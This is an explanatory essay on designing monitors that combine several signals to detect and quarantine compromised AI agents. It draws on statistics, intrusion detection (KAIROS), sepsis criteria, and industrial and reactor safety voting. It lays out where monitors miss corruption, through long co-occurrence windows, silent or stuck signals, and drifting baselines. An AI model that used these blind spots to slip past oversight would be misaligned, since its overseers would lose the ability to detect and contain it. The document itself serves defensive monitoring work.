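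To score an agent's behavior while it is running, KYA counts each type of incident, takes log₂(1 + count), multiplies it by a weight, and adds the results. Quadri argues that this favors variety, so that one attempt to use a forbidden tool plus one data leak counts for more than ten forbidden-tool attempts. With equal weights, however, the two different incidents score 2 and the ten similar ones score about 3.5. The claim holds only if a leak has at least about 2.5 times the weight of a forbidden-tool attempt.

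### Why no rule is best against every kind of corruption

Statisticians have studied this problem as one of combining p-values. A score's p-value is the probability that a healthy agent would score at least as high. In the two-signal example, the all-signals rule triggers quarantine when both p-values are below 10%, and the any-signal rule does so when either is below about 0.5%. Birnbaum (1954) proved in *Combining Independent Tests of Significance* that no single method of combining independent tests is best in general, so the right choice depends on the kinds of tests being combined.

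Birnbaum proved that any rule meeting a very mild requirement is the best possible rule against some alternative, which here means some pattern of corruption. The requirement, as Owen (2009) restates it in *Karl Pearson's Meta-Analysis Revisited*, is that a rule that acts on one set of p-values must also act if each p-value is the same or smaller. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017) start from this result because researchers' choice of a combining method often appears arbitrary.

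The all-signals rule meets the requirement, so it is the best choice for some pattern of corruption. In one such pattern, corruption moves both signals, and every score above the threshold is equally strong evidence of it, whether the score is 1.3 or 5. The rule then loses nothing by ignoring how high the scores are. Few real signals behave like this, although a check that returns only yes or no comes close.

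For bell-curve scores, Birnbaum also derived a stricter requirement. If a rule doesn't act on either of two readings, it must not act on any reading on the straight line between them. The all-signals rule fails this requirement. It doesn't act on scores of 4 and 1, or 1 and 4, but it does act on their midpoint, 2.5 and 2.5.

A rule that fails this requirement is inadmissible, meaning that some other rule with the same false-alarm rate detects every pattern of corruption at least as well and at least one pattern better. Owen notes that the requirement rules out every method that uses only the second-smallest p-value or a larger one. This includes all k-of-n rules with k of at least 2, if every signal has the same false-alarm rate. The result applies when the monitor has the actual scores. If it receives only yes-or-no verdicts, counting them may be the best it can do.

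The mixed rule fails the same test, so it can't be the best compromise either. Ronald Fisher's method, which passes, multiplies the p-values and acts when the product is below a threshold, which is 0.0013 for two signals and a 1% false-alarm rate. In the example, it detects 66% of corrupted agents when both scores move and 26% when only one does. Both figures are higher than the mixed rule's, though the mixed rule may be easier to explain to staff. Of the rules considered here, the sum detects the most corruption if less than about a quarter of cases affect only one signal, the any-signal rule detects the most if nearly all cases do, and Fisher's method detects the most in between.

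*On Combining Independent Significance Tests* (O'Reilly and Stephens, 1991) compares several methods by simulation. In one model, all the p-values tend to be small together, and values near 1 almost never occur. Another represents cases where some tests show no effect. The table gives detection rates for five tests at a 1% false-alarm rate, with each model's strength parameter set to 3. The strengths aren't comparable between the models, so only differences within a column are informative.

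| Method | All p-values small together | Some tests show no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Largest p-value (all-signals) | 48% | 19% |
| Fisher's method | 31% | 66% |
| Sum of normal scores | 50% | 58% |

The all-signals rule clearly outperforms Fisher's method in the first model, where corruption almost never leaves a signal looking normal. One normal-looking signal is then strong evidence of health, so it makes sense to withhold quarantine, as the rule does, whenever any signal looks normal. When corruption can leave some signals unaffected, this requirement makes the rule miss most cases. The sum of normal scores, used in the earlier example, does well in both models.

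Birnbaum, quoted by O'Reilly and Stephens, argued that the second assumption is probably appropriate in most applications. It suits tests of different kinds, made under different conditions, where at least one shows an effect. The first suits repetitions of the same experiment. The support agent's signals measure different things, so by this argument its operator shouldn't assume that corruption will affect all of them.

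### Hardware faults during language-model training

Processors sometimes return a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) studied which measurements reveal such faults during language model training. They trained a model with 60 million parameters for 1,000 steps on one graphics processor. In about one step in ten, they flipped a bit in the inputs to the model's matrix multiplications.

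Each run had faults in only one of 15 routines. Five of the routines belonged to the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions. The other ten belonged to the backward pass, which computes the gradient (the direction and amount by which each parameter should change). The researchers kept all randomness in the training software the same across runs, so any difference from a fault-free run came from the faults.

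| Measurement | Faults that moved it |
|---|---|
| The model's parameters | Faults in every routine |
| Gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient), normally about 2 | Only backward-pass faults, some of which raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹ or to infinity |
| Largest attention logit (a raw score for how much one word draws on another) | Only faults in one forward-pass routine, which raised it to between 3,000 and 3 × 10²⁰ |
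| Training loss (the model's prediction error), brief spikes | Some faults in two other forward-pass routines |
| Loss at the end of the run | Almost only backward-pass faults |

A monitor that required spikes in both the gradient norm and the attention logits would have missed all of these faults, because no routine produced both spikes. The any-signal rule would have caught faults of both kinds.

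Some measurements are also stronger evidence than others. Attention logits normally change smoothly during training, so Altenbernd and colleagues consider a sudden, very large jump a strong sign of corruption by itself. Small loss spikes also happen in healthy training, and the ones that faults caused disappeared at once, so a loss spike needs support from a stronger signal, as does a jump in the gradient norm. A sensible monitor for these faults would therefore act on an attention-logit spike without waiting for other evidence.

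Many faults changed the parameters without moving the loss outside its normal range. Detecting these changes required a fault-free copy of the same run, which an operator normally doesn't have. Much of this damage may be harmless, but a monitor can't detect it by combining measurements that the damage didn't affect.

The researchers then built a detector for faults that do harm the model. It measures the size of each parameter update and looks for a sudden change from one step to the next. It raises an alarm when:

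change in update size > μ / (α × √(rise in gradient norm))

Here μ is the average change in update size early in training, and α, which the researchers set to 0.05, controls the sensitivity. If the gradient norm rises by 1, the update size must change by more than 20μ. This threshold drops to 2μ if the gradient norm rises by 100, and increases to 200μ if it rises by only 0.01.

Strong evidence from one measurement can thus make up for weak evidence from the other, which an all-signals rule doesn't allow. But the formula still partly works like one, because no change in update size, however large, can trigger an alarm if the gradient norm doesn't rise at all. The detector has one exception that works like an any-signal rule. It always raises an alarm when the gradient norm is infinite or undefined.

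The researchers tested the detector on models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. At this sensitivity it raised no false alarms in fault-free training. When they repeated each step that the detector flagged, the final loss returned to its fault-free level. For the smallest model, faults had raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61. These tests used faults in the two backward-pass routines with the strongest effects, so they are good evidence that the detector catches severe gradient faults. They don't measure how well it would catch faults that disturb only one measurement. The study also covered only single processors, and faults were far more frequent than in real training systems.

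### Two of four signs of sepsis

Until 2016, doctors usually defined severe sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, with a counting rule of this kind. The definition required an infection, organ failure, and at least two of four signs of inflammation: an abnormal temperature, a fast heart rate, fast breathing (or low carbon dioxide in the blood), and an abnormal white-cell count.

*Systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria in defining severe sepsis* (Kaukonen et al., 2015) tested the rule that a patient must show at least two signs of inflammation to be classed as having severe sepsis. It used records from 172 intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand. Between 2000 and 2013, 109,663 patients had both an infection and organ failure. About one in eight of them (13,278) had fewer than two signs of inflammation, so the rule excluded them.

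These patients were less likely to die than those with two or more signs, but they were still seriously ill. In the last year of the study, 9.3% of them died, compared with 18.3% of the patients who met the definition. Each additional sign raised the odds of death by about 13%, after adjustment for other differences between patients. The risk did not jump at two signs, so the data did not support using two as the cutoff. The number of signs was useful for estimating a patient's risk, but the definition used only whether the patient had at least two.

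In a smaller study, *Systemic inflammatory response syndrome in Sepsis-3*, 93 of 631 patients had fewer than two signs. Of these, 16 had none and 77 had exactly one. For 43 of those 77, the only sign was a fast heart rate. Requiring one sign instead of two would have reduced the share of patients left out from about 15% to 2.5%.

Relaxing the rule can cause more false alarms, because the four signs are also unspecific. Pain, surgery and minor infections can speed up the heart and breathing, so many patients without sepsis have two or more signs. Kaukonen and colleagues couldn't measure this problem because they studied only patients who already had an infection and organ failure. Among these patients there were few false alarms left to remove, so requiring signs of inflammation mostly added misses, as happens when a monitor requires a weak signal in addition to a strong one.

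The excluded patients are "misses" only if sepsis is defined as infection with organ failure, and no independent test for sepsis can settle whether that definition is right. But their death rate is a good reason for doctors to treat them under any definition.

Beesley and Lanspa (2015) discussed these findings in *Why we need a new definition of sepsis* as part of the case for changing the definition. In 2016 an international task force dropped the inflammation signs and defined sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to infection. To measure it, doctors rate six organ systems from 0 to 4 and add up the scores. A patient with a suspected infection qualifies if the total rises by at least 2.

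This replaced a count of yes-or-no signs with a sum of graded scores. The total can reach the threshold when one organ gets much worse or when two each get slightly worse. The task force also proposed a quick bedside check that requires two of three signs, but international guidelines in 2021 advised against using it as the only screening test.

### Adding up weak signals in a simulated network

Security teams face a version of this problem when an attacker stays below every alarm threshold. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested ways of combining signals in a simulated company network with 200 employees and 35 log sources. In one experiment, each attack consisted of three faint anomalies affecting the same person or service within a few hours. For a person, these might be access at an unusual hour, a new device, and an unusually large amount of data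 read.

The simplest monitor used signatures, which compare each event with known bad patterns. Correlation rules added background information, such as who was on call, and counted repeated events. Fusion methods instead kept a running risk score r between 0 and 1 for each person, device or service. Whenever a signal with weight w fires, the score becomes:

1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)

Canale's fusion methods give less weight to rules that fire often. If a rule gives an event a score of s and normally fires f times a day, the basic method uses a weight of s / (1 + log(1 + f)). The best simple version, rarity-weighted fusion, discounts frequent rules more strongly, with a weight of s / (1 + f/10). A score of 0.9 then has a weight of 0.82 if the rule fires once a day, but 0.08 if it fires 100 times a day. An alert requires a risk of at least 0.7, and either two different signals or a single one with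 a weight of at least 0.5.

This rule is also mixed. Ignoring the gradual decay of the risk score, three signals with weights of 0.35 raise the risk to 0.73 and cause an alert, but two raise it to only 0.58 and don't. A single signal with a weight of 0.82 also causes an alert by itself.

The table shows how many of the faint three-part attacks each method detected. The false positives come from Canale's standard simulation, which didn't include these attacks.

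| Method | Faint attacks detected | False positives per day |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 25% | 4,640 |
| Correlation rules | 44% | 4,310 |
| Basic fusion (mild discount for frequent rules) | 66% | 290 |
| Rarity-weighted fusion (stronger discount) | 70% | 30 |
| Fusion that also spreads risk to linked accounts and devices | 88% | 688 |

Rarity-weighted fusion detected almost three times as many faint attacks as signatures did, with less than 1% as many false positives. When both were limited to ten false positives a day, fusion found 37% of all the attacks in this experiment, faint or not, and signatures found none.

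The strength of the discount made a large difference. In the standard simulation, basic fusion detected 62% of all attacks with 290 false positives a day. Requiring support from separate detectors, instead of from different rules in the same detector, reduced false positives to 78 a day and detection to 58%. The stronger discount reduced false positives to 30 a day and kept detection at 62%. A method that used only the strongest signal produced about one false positive a day but detected 16% of attacks.

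Linking related accounts and devices helped mainly with attacks that crossed several layers of the system. Canale compared fusion with and without these links, using rules tuned to the network and a limit of ten false positives a day. The links raised detection of these attacks from 62% to 81%, but raised detection of attacks within one layer only from 63% to 66%.

Without the logs from running programs and network traffic, rarity-weighted fusion detected 28% of attacks instead of 72%. Canale also tried the methods on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which came from a single log. New combinations of user and machine were so common that they set off 32,000 signals a day. The discount reduced each signal to almost nothing, and the monitor had no other source to support it, so rarity-weighted fusion found none of the 169 intrusions by a team of testers. Adding a signal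 from a neural network produced one useful alert, which covered 19 of the intrusions.

The results on simulated attacks are probably optimistic. The simulated network recorded every layer of activity and contained about 35 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would expect. Detection also depended heavily on which attack types Canale had used to tune the rules. Rarity-weighted fusion with the tuned rules detected 90% of those attack types but only 22% of the others.

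Every method that kept false alarms manageable missed bulk database reads and data copying, each of which appeared as an unusual volume in a single log. Canale then added a signal that compares each volume with the usual level for that hour of the day. With this signal, the full monitor detected 29 of the 39 attacks, up from none, and the signal raised no false positives in these runs. Canale wrote the signal after seeing which attacks were missed, so it would probably do less well on attacks that nobody had anticipated.

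For one type of attack, an unusual surge in data copying between sites, the new signal caught 11 of 14 cases on its own. Inside the full monitor it caught only 7, because a moderate surge raised an alert only if a second signal supported it. If the new signal stayed this free of false positives in use, the operator could let it raise alerts directly and catch the other four.

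## How close in time the signals must be

A monitor that waits for a second signal needs a time limit, called the co-occurrence window. Signals count as occurring together only if they fire within this window and share a unit, such as a tool call, a session with one customer, an agent or a machine.

Suppose the support agent's record signal fires at 9:05 while it is helping one customer, and its tool-call signal fires at 9:40 while it is helping another. A monitor that groups signals by agent and uses a one-hour window would count these as agreeing, but one that groups by session or uses a ten-minute window would not. A monitor that groups by machine might pair a signal from this agent with one from a different agent. A rule such as "quarantine if both signals fire" therefore has no definite false-alarm rate until its designers choose both the window and the unit by which signals are grouped.

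### Accidental coincidences

The earlier calculations gave each signal one reading per check. Many signals can instead fire at any moment, so their false alarms are a number per day. Suppose two signals fire falsely at random, independent times, on average r₁ and r₂ times a day, and the monitor pairs firings that are no more than τ apart. Around each firing of the first signal is an interval that runs from τ before it to τ after it. On average, 2τ × r₂ firings of the second signal fall in that interval. The first signal fires r₁ times a day, so:

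accidental pairs per day = 2τ × r₁ × r₂

If each signal fires falsely ten times a day, a ten-minute window (1/144 of a day) gives about 1.4 accidental pairs a day, and a one-minute window gives about 0.14. Requiring a third signal with the same rate, with all three firing within ten minutes, gives about 0.14 accidental triples a day. The formula for three signals is 3τ² × r₁ × r₂ × r₃, because any of the three can fire first and the other two must follow within τ.

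Whether the signals must come from the same agent matters as much as the window. Suppose each of ten agents sets off each signal once a day. Pairing signals regardless of agent gives 1.4 accidental pairs a day, while pairing only those from the same agent gives 0.14. But requiring the same agent would miss an attack that shows up in one agent's record searches and another agent's messages.

Some monitors instead divide the day into fixed blocks, such as 9:00 to 9:10, and require two firings in the same block. This halves the number of accidental pairs, but it also misses real pairs split by a boundary. With ten-minute blocks, two symptoms five minutes apart land in different blocks half the time.

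False firings also tend to cluster in busy periods. If both signals fired only during the same eight hours of the day, the ten-minute window would give 4.2 accidental pairs a day instead of 1.4. An operator can check for this by shifting one signal's log by exactly a week and recounting the pairs. Pairs in the shifted log can't come from a single incident, but they still reflect the daily and weekly patterns of the work.

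Physicists have used coincidences in this way since the 1920s. *Walther Bothe and Bruno Rossi* (Bonolis, 2011) describes how Bothe and Hans Geiger tested a theory that energy is conserved only on average when X-rays scatter off electrons. If the theory was right, a scattered X-ray and a recoiling electron would appear together only by chance. Bothe and Geiger set up one counter for each and counted a coincidence when both fired within a millisecond. They estimated a 1 in 400,000 probability of getting as many coincidences as they saw by chance, so they rejected the theory. Rossi later built an electronic circuit with a time window ten times shorter, which by the formula above lets through a tenth as many accidental pairs.

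### Symptoms that appear hours apart

The electron and the X-ray leave at the same instant, so physicists could shorten the window to the limits of their instruments. The symptoms of a compromised agent may appear far apart in time. Cheng, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *KAIROS*, describe a simulated attack in which the intruder tampered with a web browser and took the next step almost an hour later. A few days later, the intruder took over a mail program and used it to scan the network.

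Suppose the time between an agent's two symptoms averages two hours and follows an exponential distribution, so short gaps are the most common but some are much longer. The table shows what each window catches if both signals fire on every corrupted agent and each also fires falsely ten times a day.

| Window | Accidental pairs per day | Corrupted agents whose symptoms fall within it |
|---|---|---|
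| 1 minute | 0.14 | 0.8% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4 | 8% |
| 1 hour | 8.3 | 39% |
| 6 hours | 50 | 95% |

No window works well for signals this noisy. The six-hour window catches most of the corruption, but the second signal would also fire within that window for 99% of the first signal's false alarms, so requiring it would remove almost none of them. The ten-minute window misses more than 90% of corrupted agents.

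Reducing false firings helps more than choosing a better window, because the rate of accidental pairs is proportional to the product of the two signals' false-firing rates. Halving both rates lets the operator make the window four times as long with no more accidental pairs. If each signal fired falsely only once a day, the six-hour window would produce one accidental pair every two days.

### What waiting costs

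A long window also lets damage continue while the monitor waits. Suppose a hijacked support agent corrupts two other agents every hour by passing them the attacker's instructions in its messages. If the second signal fires two hours after the first, the hijacked agent will have corrupted four more agents by then.

In the running example, an agent on which one signal has fired is about 55 times as likely to be healthy as corrupted. Quarantining 56 such agents immediately, instead of waiting for a second signal, would isolate 55 healthy ones and prevent four further corruptions. That is worthwhile only if each further corruption is at least 14 times as bad as a false quarantine. If the alternative is an eight-hour wait, immediate quarantine would prevent 16 further corruptions, and the ratio drops to about 3.5. These ratios are too favorable to waiting, because they assume that the second signal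 always fires on corrupted agents and never on healthy ones.

The calculation changes if each newly corrupted agent also corrupts two others an hour. After two hours there would be about 54 more corrupted agents on average, and immediate quarantine would be better if a corrupted agent did at least about as much harm as a false quarantine. An operator therefore needs to know whether corruption can spread between agents before choosing a long window, unless the monitor can temporarily restrict the agent during the wait.

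### Persistence of a single signal

Some monitors require persistence, meaning that the same signal must fire several times in a row. Persistence provides different evidence from agreement between signals. It rules out brief disturbances, such as one oddly worded message, but not lasting innocent causes, such as a customer account that keeps the record score high for a whole session. If a signal has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a fifth of its false alarms have lasting causes, repeated readings within the session can't bring the rate below 1%, though adding a second signal based on different evidence might.

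De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, tested persistence on language models that fall into a loop and repeat themselves until they reach their length limit. Models write text in word fragments called tokens, and the monitors were probes that scored the model's internal activity at every token. The researchers compared alarms that required 1, 16 or 64 consecutive flagged tokens, and set the threshold for each so that at most 5% of healthy responses in a separate validation set raised an alarm.

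The table shows results for two of the three models, Llama and Mistral. These results are from "adapted" probes, which read a slightly retrained copy of the model.

| Consecutive flags required | Llama: share flagged of the 256 tokens before the loop | Llama: first alarm comes before the loop | Mistral: median delay of first alarm after the loop starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 66% | 76 tokens |
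| 16 | 61% | 65% | 78 tokens |
| 64 | 68% | 64% | 103 tokens |

Requiring longer runs raised the share of tokens flagged just before the loop, but the first alarm came no earlier. Longer runs are rarer in healthy responses, so the same 5% budget allows a lower threshold, and more tokens exceed it. However, the monitor can't raise an alarm until the run is complete. A 64-token run is complete 63 tokens after its first flag. An operator who looked only at the share of flagged tokens would wrongly conclude that the monitor now gave better warning.

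The false-alarm budget had a much larger effect on timing. With a probe that read the unmodified Llama model and needed only one flagged token, the median first alarm came 250 tokens after the start of the loop at a 1% budget, 137 tokens before it at 5%, and 368 tokens before it at 10%. AUROC doesn't measure how early an alarm comes. On the same model, a rule that fired only on the last token of a response that had reached the length limit had an AUROC of 0.999, although by then the loop had continued to the limit.

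### Adding up evidence over time

A run of consecutive flags starts again from zero whenever one reading dips below the threshold. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is more forgiving. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 to detect small, lasting changes in manufacturing. The monitor keeps a running total S and updates it with each new score x:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when its running total reaches a limit h. The allowance k, which is subtracted from each score before it is added to the total, is usually half the change the operator wants to detect. Suppose healthy scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and corruption raises the average to 1, so k is 0.5. Each healthy reading then lowers the total by 0.5 on average, until it reaches the floor of 0, while each corrupted reading raises it by 0.5 on average. If the scores are normally distributed,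 x − 0.5 is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a reading x, so the total adds up evidence just as the weighted score does. The floor prevents a long healthy history from offsetting evidence of corruption after an attacker takes over the agent.

The next table follows one agent with h set to 4. Corruption begins at the fifth reading.

| Reading | Score | Score − 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
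| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.2 (alarm) |

No single score here is above 2.33, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. A rule requiring two consecutive scores above 1 would also have missed the change, since the high scores never come twice in a row.

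Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. The table gives averages for independent bell-curve scores and compares CUSUM with a single-reading threshold that has the same false-alarm rate.

| Limit h | Healthy readings per false alarm | Readings to detect corruption, CUSUM | Readings to detect corruption, single-reading threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 6.4 | 12 |
| 4 | 340 | 8.4 | 25 |
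| 5 | 930 | 10.4 | 52 |

Each step up in h makes false alarms nearly three times rarer and adds only two readings of delay, whereas the single-reading threshold's delay doubles for the same reduction. CUSUM loses this advantage when corruption causes a large, sudden change. If scores jumped by 4 instead of 1, the single-reading threshold would need 1.1 readings on average to detect it, and CUSUM with h at 4 would need 1.7. An operator who expects both kinds of change can run both methods, with a stricter limit on each to stay within the false-alarm budget.

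CUSUM can also replace the co-occurrence window. If the signals are conditionally independent, the monitor can add their log-likelihood ratios to one running total. A suspicious record search at 9:00 then still counts when an odd tool call follows at 11:00, unless enough normal readings in between have brought the total back to 0.

A cumulative rule still has to keep false alarms within an acceptable limit. De Negri and colleagues describe an earlier loop detector, by Duan and colleagues, that applies a cumulative-sum rule to each sentence's score. The detector raised an alarm before the repetition began in 64% to 76% of loops, but it also raised one on 24% to 34% of healthy responses, which is too often for most operators to use its alarms for quarantine.

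The total also depends on what the monitor treats as normal. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulates five agents that learn from one another, one of which begins to answer with a planted phrase. The monitor raised an alarm when the group's behavior moved too many standard deviations from its average over the previous 200 steps. It clearly detected a switch that took 10 steps, but when the switch took 800, the average moved along with the behavior and most readings stayed within the limits. A fixed baseline avoids this, but in the simulation it also flagged the group's ordinary learning. CUSUM with a fixed baseline would have the same problem because it would add up harmless changes until they reached the limit.

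### Linking windows in KAIROS

Cheng and colleagues built the intrusion detector KAIROS for attacks with long pauses between steps. It treats a computer's logs as a network in which events connect processes, files and internet connections. A model trained on harmless activity predicts the type of each event, and a large prediction error means that the event was unusual. KAIROS then accumulates the errors as follows:

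1. It divides time into 15-minute windows.
2. In each window, it marks a process, file or connection as suspicious if it took part in an event with an error at least 1.5 standard deviations above the window's average, and if it is also rare in harmless activity.
3. It adds the window to a queue if they have a suspicious item in common. A window that matches no queue starts a new one.
4. It multiplies the scores of all windows in the queue, where a window's score is the average of its unusually large errors.
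5. It raises an alert if the product exceeds a threshold set on harmless data.

For example, if each window scores 3 and the threshold is 20, two linked windows have a combined score of 9, and a third raises it to 27, which triggers the alert. Raising the threshold to 50 would make false alerts rarer but delay this alert until a fourth window. Multiplying scores is the same as adding their logarithms, so each queue works much like a CUSUM. The main difference is that quiet windows don't join the queue, so they don't lower its score. Two steps of an attack can be hours apart and still count together if they involve the same suspicious item.

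KAIROS links windows, so the exact length of each one matters little. On one dataset, windows of 5 to 30 minutes gave similar results. With 60-minute windows, KAIROS missed more of the attack, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to each window containing more harmless activity.

On seven datasets of simulated attacks, KAIROS flagged all 59 windows that contained attack activity and 36 of the 2,376 that didn't. Cheng and colleagues reviewed the 36 and reclassified 20 as correct because they involved programs that the attacker might still have controlled. Even without that change, the false-alarm rate is 1.5%, which is low for a detector that had seen no attacks in training.

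These results don't show how quickly KAIROS raises an alert. An alert marks every window in the queue, so an earlier window can count as detected even if the alert came much later. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) describes one of the attacks, which lasted from 11:00 to about 12:15 and covered five linked windows. If the alert had come at the end of the fifth window, all five would still have counted as detected, although the attacker would have had about 75 minutes to work.

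## Signals that fail or are manipulated

The calculations so far are for signals that work as designed, but signals can break. A software update might change a log's format and stop the record signal from ever firing again, or a fault might make it fire on every agent. Attackers can sometimes cause either failure. The number of failures a monitor can tolerate depends on how many signals it requires before quarantine.

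### Counting the failures that defeat a rule

Under a k-of-n rule, the monitor misses all corruption if n − k + 1 signals are stuck silent, because only k − 1 can still fire. If k signals are stuck firing, it quarantines every agent. Requiring one more signal for quarantine therefore means that it takes one more stuck signal to quarantine every agent, but one fewer to miss all corruption.

| Rule | Silent signals that block all detection | Stuck firing signals that quarantine every agent |
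|---|---|---|
| Any of three | 3 | 1 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |

Only the two-of-three rule keeps working after any single signal fails, whether that signal goes silent or fires when it shouldn't. A monitor that quarantines when at least k of its n signals fire can tolerate f silent signals only if at least k others still work, so n − f ≥ k. To tolerate f false signals, it must require more than f signals to fire, so k ≥ f + 1. Together these give n ≥ 2f + 1, so tolerating two failures takes at least five signals. With two signals, no counting rule can tolerate a single failure that could be of either kind.

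Even when a rule still works after a signal fails, its false-alarm and detection rates change. The next table uses the support agent's three signals, each with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% detection rate. Each cell gives the rule's false-alarm rate, followed by its detection rate.

| Rule | All signals work | One stuck silent | One stuck firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three | 14.3%, 99.9% | 9.75%, 99% | 100%, 100% |
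| Two of three | 0.73%, 97.2% | 0.25%, 81% | 9.75%, 99% |
| All three | 0.0125%, 72.9% | 0%, 0% | 0.25%, 81% |

If one signal is stuck firing, the two-of-three rule acts whenever either of the others fires, and false alarms rise from 724 to about 9,740 in 100,000 checks. Staff would notice this quickly. A signal that is stuck silent is harder to notice because a working signal is also usually silent when agents are healthy.

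A signal that stops raising its usual false alarms may have stopped working. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a working signal has only a 0.6% chance of staying silent through 100 healthy checks in a row, so staff should investigate a silence that long. At a rate of 0.01%, it would take about 30,000 checks for silence to look suspicious, so the operator has to test the signal on examples of known corruption.

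### Voting in industrial safety systems

Refineries and chemical plants have safety systems that shut down a process when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Engineers write a k-of-n rule as "koon", so 2oo3 means two out of three. A failure on demand occurs when the system doesn't shut down the process in a real emergency, and a spurious trip is a shutdown without one. In this field, both errors come mainly from broken equipment, but a security monitor also makes them when all its signals work.

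GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, an extract from an engineering textbook, compares the main arrangements of controllers.

| Voting rule | Average probability of failure on demand | Probability of a spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
| One controller (1oo1) | 0.054% | 0.024% |
| One out of two (1oo2) | 0.0011% | 0.048% |
| Two out of two (2oo2) | 0.107% | 0.0005% |
| Two out of three (2oo3) | 0.0035% | 0.0016% |

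Compared with a single controller, 1oo2 makes failure on demand 48 times less likely but doubles the probability of a spurious trip. 2oo2 makes spurious trips 46 times less likely but doubles the probability of failure on demand. 2oo3 makes both about 15 times less likely. It doesn't match the better two-controller design on either measure, because it has three pairs of controllers that could fail together.

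The international standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions on four levels. Level 3 covers average probabilities of failure on demand from 0.01% to 0.1%. On these figures alone, the single controller qualifies for level 3, but adding a second controller and requiring both to agree before the system acts (a 2oo2 vote) raises the probability to just above that range.

Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, gives an approximation for 1oo2, where P is a single controller's average probability of failure on demand and β is the fraction of dangerous hidden failures with a common cause:

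1oo2 failure on demand ≈ (4/3) × P² + β × P

The factor of 4/3 arises because hidden failures accumulate between tests, so both controllers are most likely to be broken just before the next test. The formula gives the textbook's 0.0011% if β is about 2%. Nearly all the remaining failures on demand would then come from common causes.

Groot's formula gives the fraction of time a single controller is broken without anyone knowing. It is half the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests, since a hidden failure lasts half that time on average. Suppose each of the support agent's signals breaks silently once a year on average. With monthly tests, each signal is broken about 4% of the time. The all-signals rule is then unable to detect corruption about 12% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the two-of-three rule. Weekly tests reduce the 12% to about 3%.

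*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) reports that IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, requires designers to specify a spurious trip rate. It also says that safety engineers often focus on failure on demand and are unfamiliar with spurious trips. Operators of security monitors may tend to make the opposite mistake, because they see false alarms every day and may never learn of a miss.

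The failure counts hold only if one broken unit doesn't affect the others. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a two-of-three system that shut down a turbine after one controller had degraded over ten minutes. The logs showed fire, gas and emergency-button signals at once, although there was no emergency. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, likewise warns in its guidance that a hidden fault shared by digital components can start a safety function when it isn't needed.

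### Testing one of a reactor's four channels

Many nuclear reactors measure each sign of danger with four separate channels and shut down if any two detect it. The reactor can still shut down if two channels fail to respond, and a false alarm from one channel won't shut it down. A channel can't do its normal job while staff test it, so the plant must choose how to count it. According to Curtiss-Wright's *Reactor Protection System (RPS) Testing* (2023), some plants count it as detecting danger, so any one of the other three can shut down the reactor. Many now leave it out, so two of the other three must detect danger.

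To compare these choices, suppose each working channel has a 1% chance of being stuck silent and a 1% chance of being stuck firing, and that channels fail independently. These probabilities are illustrative.

| Rule | Failures to shut down, per million emergencies | False shutdowns, per million checks |
|---|---|---|
| Two of four (normal operation) | 4 | 592 |
| One of three (tested channel counts as firing) | 1 | 29,701 |
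| Two of three (tested channel left out) | 298 | 298 |
| One from each of two pairs | 200 | 396 |

Counting the tested channel as firing gives the best protection in an emergency, but it makes false shutdowns 50 times as likely as in normal operation. Leaving the channel out makes failure to shut down about 75 times as likely, though only during the test. If tests took 1% of the time, the average chance of failing to shut down would rise from 4 to about 7 per million. Curtiss-Wright, which sells equipment for this kind of testing, says the NRC allows it for a limited time because the added risk is very small.

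The last row of the table describes a design used in some boiling-water reactors, where at least one channel in each of two pairs must fire. Two silent channels can block a shutdown if they belong to the same pair, whereas blocking a two-of-four rule takes three. An operator who adds conditions about which signals must agree should therefore recount how many failures the rule can tolerate.

### The 737 MAX and its angle-of-attack sensors

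On the Boeing 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, an automatic function that pushes the aircraft's nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, a single sensor was acceptable because the safety analysis had classed MCAS as non-hazardous.

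The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), links two crashes to false readings from a single sensor on each aircraft. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On the Lion Air aircraft, a repair had left the sensor miscalibrated and nobody had noticed. Whenever the pilots corrected the trim and released the switch, the flight control software, MCAS, could push the nose down again five seconds later.

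The redesigned software reads both sensors and ignores a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor should therefore no longer trigger MCAS, because both would have to read too high by similar amounts. But one faulty sensor can now keep MCAS from acting when the angle really is too high. The software can't tell which of two sensors is wrong. With a third, it could identify the one that disagrees with the others.

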